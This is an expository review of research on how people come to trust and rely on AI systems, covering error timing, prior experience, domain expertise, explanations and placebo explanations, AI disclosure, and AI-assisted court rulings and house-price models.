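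In the later experiment, Kahr and colleagues found that trust and reliance were higher when the adviser was accurate. Trust in the accurate adviser also grew from case to case. Human-like explanations increased reliance on the accurate adviser but not on the poor one, which is what a designer would want. However, this comparison between whole systems doesn't show whether people could spot the accurate adviser's occasional bad estimates. The team repeated the experiment with comparable results.

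A few studies have compared how accuracy and other information about a system affect trust. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would commit further crimes. Their choices depended most on the size of the training data, who had made the algorithm, and its stated accuracy. They paid less attention to the model's transparency and to whether its training data were relevant, which is worrying because a large set of irrelevant data is a poor basis for trust. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that stated and observed accuracy generally affected trust more than the model's confidence in each prediction did, even though that confidence might have helped people judge particular answers.

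### How mistakes lower trust

A wrong answer can affect trust only if it seems wrong to the user. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation*, tested whether errors affect trust by surprising the user. They asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job in insurance and finance. Participants could read each applicant's CV and saw a score that they believed came from an algorithm. Three of the scores were accurate, judged by ratings collected earlier from psychology graduate students, and three were 40% too low. After each applicant, participants reported on five-point scales whether they had expected the score and how much they trusted the algorithm.

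Participants noticed that something was wrong. Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 14.7 points on average and from the wrong ones by 26.9. Average trust was 2.97 after accurate scores and 2.53 after wrong ones. To see how much of this 0.44 drop went through surprise, the researchers multiplied two numbers. Wrong scores raised surprise by 0.62 points, and each extra point of surprise went with 0.72 points less trust:

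0.62 × 0.72 ≈ 0.45

This is practically the whole drop. Once the researchers took surprise into account, accuracy had no remaining effect on trust.

Surprise explained less of what people did, accounting for 5.3 of the extra 12.3 points by which they departed from the wrong scores. The researchers suggest that anchoring also affects ratings, keeping them close to a number people have just seen, whether or not it surprises them. A recruiter may find a score absurdly low and still give the applicant a lower rating than she would have given without seeing it.

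The evidence that surprise is the cause is weaker than the arithmetic suggests. The researchers varied the accuracy of the scores, but they measured surprise rather than varying it, and they measured it at the same time as trust. People who already distrusted the algorithm may have been more likely to say its score was unexpected. The analysis also departs from the plan the researchers registered before collecting data, which did not give surprise this central role.

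Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered each score. For the wrong scores, the researchers shifted the bars downwards too, so that a careful reader could catch the mistake. One chart, for example, counted an applicant's English against him although his CV described him as fluent. People who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. They also found those scores no more surprising, contrary to what Hunsicker and colleagues had expected. For accurate scores, the charts made little difference. People with charts also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), so the charts seem to have reassured them without leading them to check. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers tested only one kind of chart and one large, consistent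 error.

### When accuracy is a poor guide

High accuracy is a good reason to trust a system only if the figure applies to the cases the user will meet. A test result is an average over a particular set of cases, and a different mix can change it a great deal. The classifier in the earlier example got 95% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones right, and it reached 80% overall only because two thirds of its cases were easy. In a specialist clinic where two thirds are hard, the same classifier's accuracy would fall to 65%. New patients may also differ in ways that make every case harder, and some medical systems have done much worse in new hospitals than in their developers' tests. Yin and colleagues suggest publishing a summary of the model's training and test data to help users judge whether a figure applies to them.

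A single accuracy figure also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. If 5 in 100 patients on a ward develop sepsis, a system that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate but misses all five. A doctor might reasonably prefer a less accurate system that misses fewer patients. Users seem to care which kinds of mistakes a system makes. In a survey by Kay, Patel and Kientz that Yin and colleagues cite, people judging hypothetical classifiers tended to give more weight to the share of real cases a system catches than to the share of its alarms that are correct.

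Users often can't learn from experience which cases a system handles badly, because they never find out whether its answers were right. A bank that rejects a loan application will not discover whether the applicant would have repaid. A doctor who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alarm may not know whether a patient who recovers had sepsis. People can also miss mistakes when they have the evidence in front of them. In the hiring experiment, participants had every applicant's CV, yet they rated the algorithm's overall accuracy 2.72 out of 5 after three accurate scores and 2.51 after three that were far too low.

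According to research cited by He and colleagues, when people received little feedback on a model's performance, their trust and reliance depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. This works well if their confidence is justified. If it isn't, a system that shares their mistakes will seem accurate, and one that could correct them will seem faulty. Hunsicker and colleagues acknowledge that an unexpected answer is sometimes right, but the only surprises in their experiment were the algorithm's mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would also lose trust in a system that surprised them by being right.

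## How does prior experience change trust in an AI system?

A person can have experience with a particular AI system, with its subject matter and with AI in general. A radiologist, for example, may have used one AI system for a month, read mammograms for fifteen years and chatted with a language model every evening. Only her month using the system gives her direct evidence of how accurate it is. Her knowledge of mammograms affects whether she notices its mistakes, and her familiarity with AI affects what she expects before she sees its first answer.

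### How much a short record can show

People often judge a system by a handful of answers, which is weak evidence. A system that is 90% accurate has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting its first ten answers right. The chance is about 11% for a system that is 80% accurate and about 3% for one that is 70% accurate. A perfect run of ten is therefore good evidence that a system's accuracy is above 70%, but not that it is as high as 90%.

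A slightly longer record doesn't help much, because 18 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 70% to 97%. To be reasonably confident that a system is right at least 95% of the time, a user would need to see 59 correct answers in a row, or 299 for 99%.

When a system is usually right, a mistake is stronger evidence about its accuracy than a correct answer is. If a user is unsure whether a system is 90% or 70% accurate, a correct answer is about 1.3 times as likely from the better system, but a mistake is three times as likely from the worse one, so it takes between four and five correct answers to offset one mistake. Someone who loses trust faster than she gained it may therefore be reasoning well.

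If an AI system hasn't changed, the order of its past answers shouldn't affect how much a user trusts it after seeing them all. An error in the first answer is as much evidence about the system's accuracy as an error in the twentieth. Recent answers should count for more only if the system may have changed.

### First impressions and the timing of errors

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 people who used a simulated house-search assistant in three sessions over a week. Twice per session, participants had to find the one house out of 12 that met a client's requirements, such as a maximum rent. They could search by hand or ask the assistant for a suggestion. Within a session, the assistant's suggestions were either both right or both wrong, and eight groups of participants covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions.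 After each session, participants filled in the trust scale by Jian and colleagues.

When the assistant was right in only one of the three sessions, people who had the good session first reported more trust on average than people who had it last. Their average did not differ significantly from that of people who had one bad session followed by two good ones. Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions are highly influential. But order made no significant difference among the groups with two good sessions, and averaging over the week may exaggerate the effect. If trust takes time to fade, a good first session will also raise the ratings in later sessions, while a good last session can raise only one rating.

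In the third session, people's behavior depended much more on how good the assistant was then than on how good it had been earlier. Among those who asked for its suggestion, about 70% accepted it if the third session was their only good one. If the first session was their only good one, 7% accepted the suggestion in the first task and 21% in the second. They could check a suggested house against the client's requirements, so they didn't have to rely on their memory of the assistant.

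In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people evaluate 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI system's advice, which contained a single error either early or late in the series. Trust fell after the error in both cases, but recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers suggest that people who have seen a system do well become more tolerant of an occasional mistake.

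It seems sensible for users to react more strongly to an early error. A system that errs on its second case has been right in one of two cases, while a system that first errs on its twelfth has been right in eleven of twelve. It would be a mistake to stay distrustful after many correct answers had followed, but participants generally did not.

A later experiment seems to point the other way. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with a classifier's verdicts and asked them to imagine working in military security or social media moderation. For most participants, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. Trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last.

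The timing of the trust measurements helps reconcile the two experiments. Freel and colleagues asked people to rate their trust once, after the final image, so those who saw a late error had no chance to see the classifier recover. Kahr and colleagues tracked how trust fell and recovered. Trust probably drops right after an error and rises again as correct answers follow, so a single rating at the end will make late errors look especially harmful.

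The evidence about late errors is also rather fragile. Individual conditions differed significantly only in the military setting. When Freel and colleagues left out participants who had seen no error, severity and timing each still mattered, but the extra damage from late errors that were also severe was no longer statistically significant.

First impressions can still distort people's reliance on an AI system over longer periods. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. Across its studies, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so when a system's performance changed, they relied on it too much or too little for a time.

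### Repairing trust after errors

The simplest way for a system to regain trust is to become more accurate. In the house-search study, people who had one bad session followed by two good ones reported increasing trust after each good session. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have seemed to be learning, although its suggestions were scripted.

Designers can also try to repair lost trust with a message. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared four such messages. They asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had correctly named pictures of either shapes or animals. Half the pictures were familiar, such as a rectangle or a cat, and half were unfamiliar, such as an invented shape or a markhor (a wild goat). The AI got 80% of the first ten pictures right, 20% of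 the next ten and 80% of the last ten. Before the last ten, four of the five groups each read a different message, in which the AI apologised, denied blame, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The fifth group read no message.

The period of low accuracy reduced average trust from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 in the shape task, and from 4.42 to 3.72 in the animal task. Without a message, better accuracy restored only part of the loss. Telling people about an update worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, and higher than it had been before accuracy fell. An apology came second, though in direct comparisons it was significantly better only than a denial. Neither a promise nor a denial did significantly better than no message.

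The AI was equally accurate in all five groups, so the extra trust after the update message came from the message itself. Users should probably be told about a real update, because it is a good reason to give less weight to old mistakes. But the same message could restore trust in a system that has not improved.

Studies disagree on whether apologies repair trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust, three in which it did not, and one in which it damaged trust further. One theory is that a genuine apology has to include an explanation of what went wrong. *AI Apology* (2024), a review, reports some experimental support for including an explanation but no consensus.

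### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known lines of research seem to disagree about whether people trust algorithms more or less than human judgment. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and had therefore seen its errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

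In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people for numerical estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The experiments differ in at least three ways. Dietvorst and colleagues showed some participants the model's mistakes, while participants in the main experiments by Logg and colleagues did not learn whether the advice was any good. Dietvorst and colleagues also often had people choose between the model and their own judgement, while Logg and colleagues mainly compared an algorithm with other people. When Logg and colleagues let participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Finally, people betting on a forecaster must pick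 one, whereas people revising an estimate can move part of the way towards the advice.

The two findings are compatible. People may start out with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and an even higher one of themselves, then lose some trust in algorithms when they see errors. This would fit He and colleagues' suspicion that people under-use accurate systems because they overrate their own ability. Mistakes are strong evidence, as the arithmetic above shows, so it is reasonable to lose some trust after seeing them. It becomes a bias when people abandon a model for a forecaster they have seen do worse.

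Labelling advice as coming from an AI system does not always change its effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, believing it came from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent in both cases.

### Correcting a system's mistakes

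One proposed remedy for algorithm aversion is to give people some control. In a 2018 study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. One might also expect people to trust a system more if they can correct its errors.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that people trusted a system less when they were asked to correct its errors. They showed 153 people 90 images in three rounds, with boxes that a simulated system had drawn around human faces. Everyone marked each result as right or wrong. About half also corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and were told that the system would learn from their corrections. Depending on the participant, the system's accuracy rose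 from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, but everyone saw 18 errors in total.

People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked the results. The difference was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust, and it did not depend on whether the system improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people who spend time fixing errors remember them better. The people making corrections may also have found the work a nuisance.

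The same team tried to find out why in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026). Their first experiment separated the act of correcting the system from the belief that it was learning. There were 107 participants, including some from the 2020 study, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80%. People who made corrections were more likely to think that the system had got worse. The paper's summary reports that correcting lowered trust, but the analysis of this experiment found no significant effect on trust.

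In two further experiments, 144 crowd workers and 94 students reviewed a classifier that sorted passages into history and computer science. Some could change the list of five words the classifier marked as most important. Changing the list made no detectable difference to trust or perceived accuracy. The researchers think this is because the choice of words is partly a matter of opinion, so people felt they were adapting the system to their own way of thinking rather than fixing its mistakes.

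This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. The text task also differed from the face task in other ways, notably by showing people which words had influenced the classifier. The 2026 face experiment found no significant effect on trust either, so the contrast between facts and opinions depends largely on the 2020 result. Participants had to make corrections, so it's also unclear what happens when corrections are voluntary, as they are in most products.

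### Knowledge of the subject

People can learn from a system's mistakes only if they notice them. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested this with a simulated classifier that named insects and spiders. Of the 116 participants, some had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology and the rest knew little about it. Everyone saw the same 40 pictures, each with a label and a heatmap that an entomologist had drawn. The classifier was right on 19 and wrong on 21. Half the participants saw all the correct answers first, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

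For novices, the order in which they saw the classifier's correct answers and errors made no significant difference. Their trust stayed high even though the classifier was wrong more than half the time. People who knew the subject and saw the errors first had lower trust on average than every other group. Those who knew the subject and saw the correct answers first changed their trust ratings the most, lowering them once the errors began.

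The experienced group that saw errors first had low trust in the classifier, which Nourani and colleagues treat as the result of a harmful first impression. This is only partly fair, because a classifier with 47.5% accuracy deserves little trust, and this group's average trust may have best matched the classifier's overall performance. The clearer problem is that the group's trust changed little when a long run of correct answers followed.

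People who can check only some of a system's answers tend to use those to judge the rest. In the experiment on shapes and animals, the odds that participants accepted the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just named a familiar one correctly. This approach works when a system is equally good at the cases people can check and the ones they can't. In this experiment, though, participants correctly judged whether the AI was right on only about half of the unfamiliar pictures, which is no better than guessing.

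Even long experience of a subject may not be enough when a mistake is hard to see. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Sánchez gives a detailed account of the experiment. The radiologists had to rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested rating was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which were there to make the system credible. It was wrong for 12 of the next 40. The radiologists rated this share of mammograms correctly:

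| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated between two and three correctly on average, and very experienced readers between five and six. Experience more than doubled accuracy on these mammograms, but even the most experienced group rated more than half of them incorrectly. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference.

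The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a misleading sample. The system was right on 70% of the 40 mammograms that followed, and a system that accurate would get its first ten right only about 3% of the time. Every radiologist saw this opening run, so we can't tell how much it contributed to the over-reliance.

Sánchez points out that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The figures therefore show that experienced doctors can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals. The three groups were also small, with only 27 members in total.

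The entomology students seem to have resisted errors better than the radiologists did, and the tasks may explain part of the difference. Nourani and colleagues asked participants directly whether each answer was correct, while the radiologists had to give their own rating with a suggested one in view. Judging a mammogram is also harder than seeing that a picture does not show a tarantula, so an expert who disagrees with a suggestion has more reason to doubt her own judgment.

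### Experience with AI in general

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined how experience of AI affects trust in it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI leaned slightly against its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most knowledge. A little familiarity may make people confident in AI without teaching them where it fails.

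In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally more open to using it. These people did not think AI was more capable or more ethical. The researchers attribute their openness to AI seeming more magical to people who don't understand how it works. However, being open to using AI is not the same as trusting it, since someone may want to try a system out of curiosity.

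A large survey suggests the opposite. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. People who reported more training in AI and more knowledge of it also tended to report trusting and using it more. The results may differ partly because the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they knew, whereas Tully and colleagues tested participants' knowledge. People who are comfortable with AI may rate their knowledge highly whether or not they could pass a test.

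Surveys like this can't show whether using AI leads people to trust it or trusting AI leads people to use it. If daily chatbot users report more trust than people who rarely use chatbots, using them may have raised their trust. But people who already trusted chatbots were also more likely to become daily users, and those who caught one making things up may have stopped. A third factor, such as a job in technology, could increase both use and trust. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give some people access to a system and withhold it from others, then measure both groups' trust over time. Wider use also doesn't guarantee that the public will trust AI. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Euronews, August 2026) reported that surveys in Europe and the United States had found people more wary of AI than impressed by it.

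General familiarity may matter less once people have a particular system to judge. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that the house-search assistant's accuracy had a much larger effect on participants' trust than their age or how much they liked to engage with technology, both of which had small effects. They found no significant effect of education, gender, country of origin or having studied computer science.

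Training in AI also doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Half could consult ordinary suggestions from a language model, and the other half could consult suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The second group reasoned less accurately. The course therefore didn't fully protect these doctors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because it included no untrained physicians.

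In the Eindhoven thesis's studies, which also included interviews with logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years, people became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with a system. The thesis warns that this was not always appropriate. A planner who knows that her tool underestimates journey times in snow can safely tolerate the error and correct for it, but if she has merely got used to occasional errors, she may stop checking the cases where they matter.

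## Do transparency and explanations make people trust AI more?

People tend to trust AI systems slightly more when the systems come with explanations, though the effect varies widely between studies and sometimes reverses. The broadest estimate comes from Atf and Lewis, who searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 and did a meta-analysis (a weighted average of earlier findings) of 90 studies. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

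Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.196 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The other 96% is due to everything else, such as the system's accuracy, the task and the person's attitude to technology. A 4% share can still produce a noticeable difference between groups. If half the people in an experiment received explanations, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that their average trust was higher by about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With a difference of 0.4, a randomly chosen person with an explanation would report more trust than a randomly chosen person without one about 61% of the time.

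The studies behind this average differ widely in their results. The paper's measure of heterogeneity, I², is 78%, meaning that about 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Based on the paper's estimate of how much the true effects vary, a new study of the same kind could have a true correlation anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. A designer can't assume that adding an explanation to a particular product will raise trust.

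The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. It describes the correlation as "moderate" in the abstract but "weak" in the results section. "Weak" is correct on the scale it cites, where the term covers correlations from 0.1 to 0.3. Elsewhere the paper gives the correlation as 0.194, with an interval of 0.174 to 0.210 and a Z-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 7.68. These numbers can't all be right, because a Z-value of 7.68 would imply an interval of about 0.14 to 0.24. The figure of 0.196 is safer to use because it fits its own interval and Z-value.

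A more serious problem is that it's unclear what the 90 studies measured. Atf and Lewis say they excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, yet they count 30 studies that assessed trust through methods such as interviews and observation, and they don't explain how they got correlations from these. They also don't separate experiments, in which only some people receive explanations, from surveys that ask people how explainable a system seems. In a survey, people who like a system may rate it as both clear and trustworthy, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect. The correlation of 0.196 is therefore a rough guide to how closely explainability and trust are related, and weaker evidence that one causes the other.

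### Explanations that contain no information

An explanation can raise trust by giving the user a good reason to think an answer is right. It may also raise trust merely because it is there. The classic evidence for this possibility comes from an experiment with a photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people who were about to use a copier at a New York university and ask to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed:

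| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a small request that comes with a reason, without paying attention to the reason's content. When the favour was large, people seem to have paid more attention, and the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason.

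The experiment is weak evidence that any reason will do, although later writers often cite it as proof. Each small-favour group had only 15 or 16 people. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) that the 33-point rise from an empty reason has a standard error of 14 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points. Gelman also describes copier experiments that Valerie Folkes published in 1985, which did not reproduce the result but used somewhat different requests.

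In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on a mock-up of a nutrition app with simulated recommendations. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was of each recommendation. The other ten saw placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information. In one of these, the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account".

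Nine of the ten people given placebo explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with all ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none. Eight people with placebo explanations also felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, as did six with real explanations and two with none. The app recommended salad for lunch, which four people in each group with explanations chose and nobody in the group without them did.

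These groups were very small, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. If the placebo explanations had no effect, all four people who chose salad would still end up in the same group of ten about 9% of the time. The placebo texts also had some content. One promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have chosen it because they believed the promise, not just because they saw something that looked like a reason.

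Based on their experiment, Eiband and colleagues recommend that studies of explanations include a placebo group. If researchers compare real explanations only with no explanation, they can't tell whether any extra trust comes from what the explanations say.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model. Participants had to classify how large a prediction error was. All of them saw the input features, a feature attribution and some performance figures. Some also read a written explanation of the case, and others read one written about a different case. Average confidence was 3.81 with no written explanation, 3.95 with the matching one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. The rise with mismatched explanations was of borderline significance, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Neither kind made participants detectably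 more accurate. If participants had compared the text closely with the case, a mismatched explanation should have lowered their confidence.

Such results may arise because people treat explanations as a general sign of competence, a possibility that Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) discuss in *To Trust or to Think*. On this view, users notice that the system can give reasons, conclude that it is capable, and extend that impression to all its answers instead of weighing each explanation on its merits. This is often a reasonable way to judge people, since someone who can explain an answer usually knows more than someone who can't. It is much less reliable for AI, because a developer can attach fluent explanations to a poor model as easily as to a good one.

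A feeling of understanding may play a similar role. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people saw visual explanations of an AI system's decisions, with or without text from a language model describing them. The text made people feel they understood the decisions better and trust the AI more, and those who felt they understood more tended to trust more. But as the nutrition app showed, people can feel they understand an algorithm after reading almost nothing about it, so researchers need to test understanding separately, for instance by asking people to predict the system's next answer.

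People do sometimes respond to the content of an explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. People who saw explanations that did not make sense significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had used it and seen its answers. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had been winners or losers. Some received plausible explanations that did not describe how the AI had actually reached its prediction. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who received no explanation, and participants generally leaned towards their own intuition.

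These findings limit the competence account. An explanation may make a system more credible when the user has no opinion or doesn't look closely, but less credible when the reasons look odd or the user already has a different answer in mind. This would also fit Papenmeier and colleagues' test of tweet classifiers, in which a list of influential words lowered trust in an accurate system.

### When more openness fails to raise trust

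René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) is the best-known evidence that a system can reveal too much. About a hundred students on an online course graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for overly harsh or generous graders. One group saw only their final grade. A second group also read an explanation of how the algorithm worked and why it adjusted grades. A third group saw all of this, plus the original grades from their peers and how the algorithm had changed them.

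Students who got about the grade they expected trusted the system about equally whatever they saw. Those who got a lower grade than they expected had little trust in it without an explanation and more when the procedure was explained. Also showing them the original grades and the adjustments removed this benefit. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for a middle level of transparency.

One modest experiment is weak support for that conclusion, especially since the result depends on the disappointed students, who were only part of the sample. The groups also received different kinds of information, not just different amounts. A disappointed student who reads an account of the procedure learns how the system is meant to be fair, while one who sees a list of grades can dispute something specific, such as a peer's mark that was higher than her final grade. So the extra detail might have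 lowered trust even if it had been short and easy to read. The loss of trust may not have been a bad outcome, because some students may have found a real fault in their grades.

In other cases, extra detail makes little difference because people have already decided for other reasons. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a digital tool that showed their carbon footprints. The residents valued the full account of the data and calculations, but it did not noticeably change whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they knew that researchers had built it and that no company was trying to profit from it. In Lee and See's terms, information about the tool's purpose mattered more to them than information about its process.

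The effect of an explanation also depends on whether people can compare answers. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a language model's answers whatever kind of explanation came with them. When they could compare several answers, they trusted those with explanations more and ranked those with false explanations lower. Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so an experiment that asks people to rank several may overstate how much explanations affect trust in ordinary use.

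### Telling people that AI was involved

Transparency sometimes means only that people disclose their use of AI. Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants consistently trusted someone who disclosed using AI for work, such as a professor who used it for grading, less than someone who said nothing about it. The loss of trust was smaller, but did not disappear, among participants who viewed technology favourably or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to participants seeing AI use as less legitimate, because it departed from the proper way to do the work.

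This result is compatible with the finding that transparency raises trust, because the experiments make different comparisons. A student who hears nothing about AI will probably assume that her professor read the essay. After the disclosure, she compares an AI-assisted grade with the careful human reading she had imagined. In an experiment on explanations, everybody already knows that AI is involved, and the comparison is between an AI system that gives reasons and one that doesn't.

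A disclosure gives the student a reason to doubt the grade but no way to check it. An explanation of which parts of her essay lost marks would at least let her look for a mistake. Schilke and Reimann also mostly measured trust in the professor or colleague, which can fall even if people's opinion of the AI stays the same.

People still have reason to disclose their use of AI. In the same research, trust in someone fell even further when a third party exposed the AI use. And if the student's trust depended on believing that a person had read her essay, hiding the AI use would have preserved trust based on a false belief.

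### Court rulings

Courts are a demanding test of explanations because the person receiving a decision may have lost money or liberty. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than proceedings before a human one. The gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret or when the parties had a hearing. An explanation might therefore restore some of the perceived fairness that a court loses by using AI.

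Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested explanations for people on the losing side. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes the study. The researchers asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third read no explanation. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales:

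| Rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

These are large changes for a few sentences of text, but the explanations mostly moved people from distrust to near the middle of the scale. People who read them still leaned towards making an appeal.

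The researchers found that explanations raised trust by making the process seem fairer and, above all, by making people feel that the court respected them. This feeling accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. The researchers varied the explanations but not how respected people felt, so the figure depends on assumptions about what caused what. If it is roughly right, much of the benefit came from the court's willingness to explain itself, and a polite but uninformative text might have worked nearly as well. The study had no placebo group, so it can't rule this out.

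Imagining a lost case is also very different from losing one. A person with a real claim would know the facts, might have a lawyer, and would have much more reason to read the explanation critically. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of the effects on people whose own UK cases had gone through an AI-assisted process.

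### House prices

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured what people did with an AI system instead of relying on ratings of trust. Their online experiment with 236 people tested two kinds of counterfactual explanation for a model that predicts house prices. Suppose the model predicts a price of €350,000 for a house with 100 square metres of floor space. A point counterfactual might show that the prediction would have passed €400,000 if the house had 120 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 115 to 140 square metres, which reveals more about how the model behaves.

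Each participant saw point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, scores for how much each feature mattered, or no explanation. They first estimated house prices while seeing the model's predictions. Next, without seeing its predictions, they estimated the price and what the model would predict. Finally, for each new house, they chose whether to use the model's prediction or make their own estimate.

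In the final part, people who had seen interval counterfactuals chose the model significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation. The other two kinds of explanation made no significant difference. Röber and colleagues describe this choice as demonstrated trust, although it measures reliance.

The effect disappeared in half of the final trials, when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. All four groups then chose the model more than half the time, at similar rates. People who can't see important facts probably have little confidence in their own estimate, so they defer to the model whether or not they have seen an explanation. The result suggests that explanations have more influence when people feel able to make the decision themselves.

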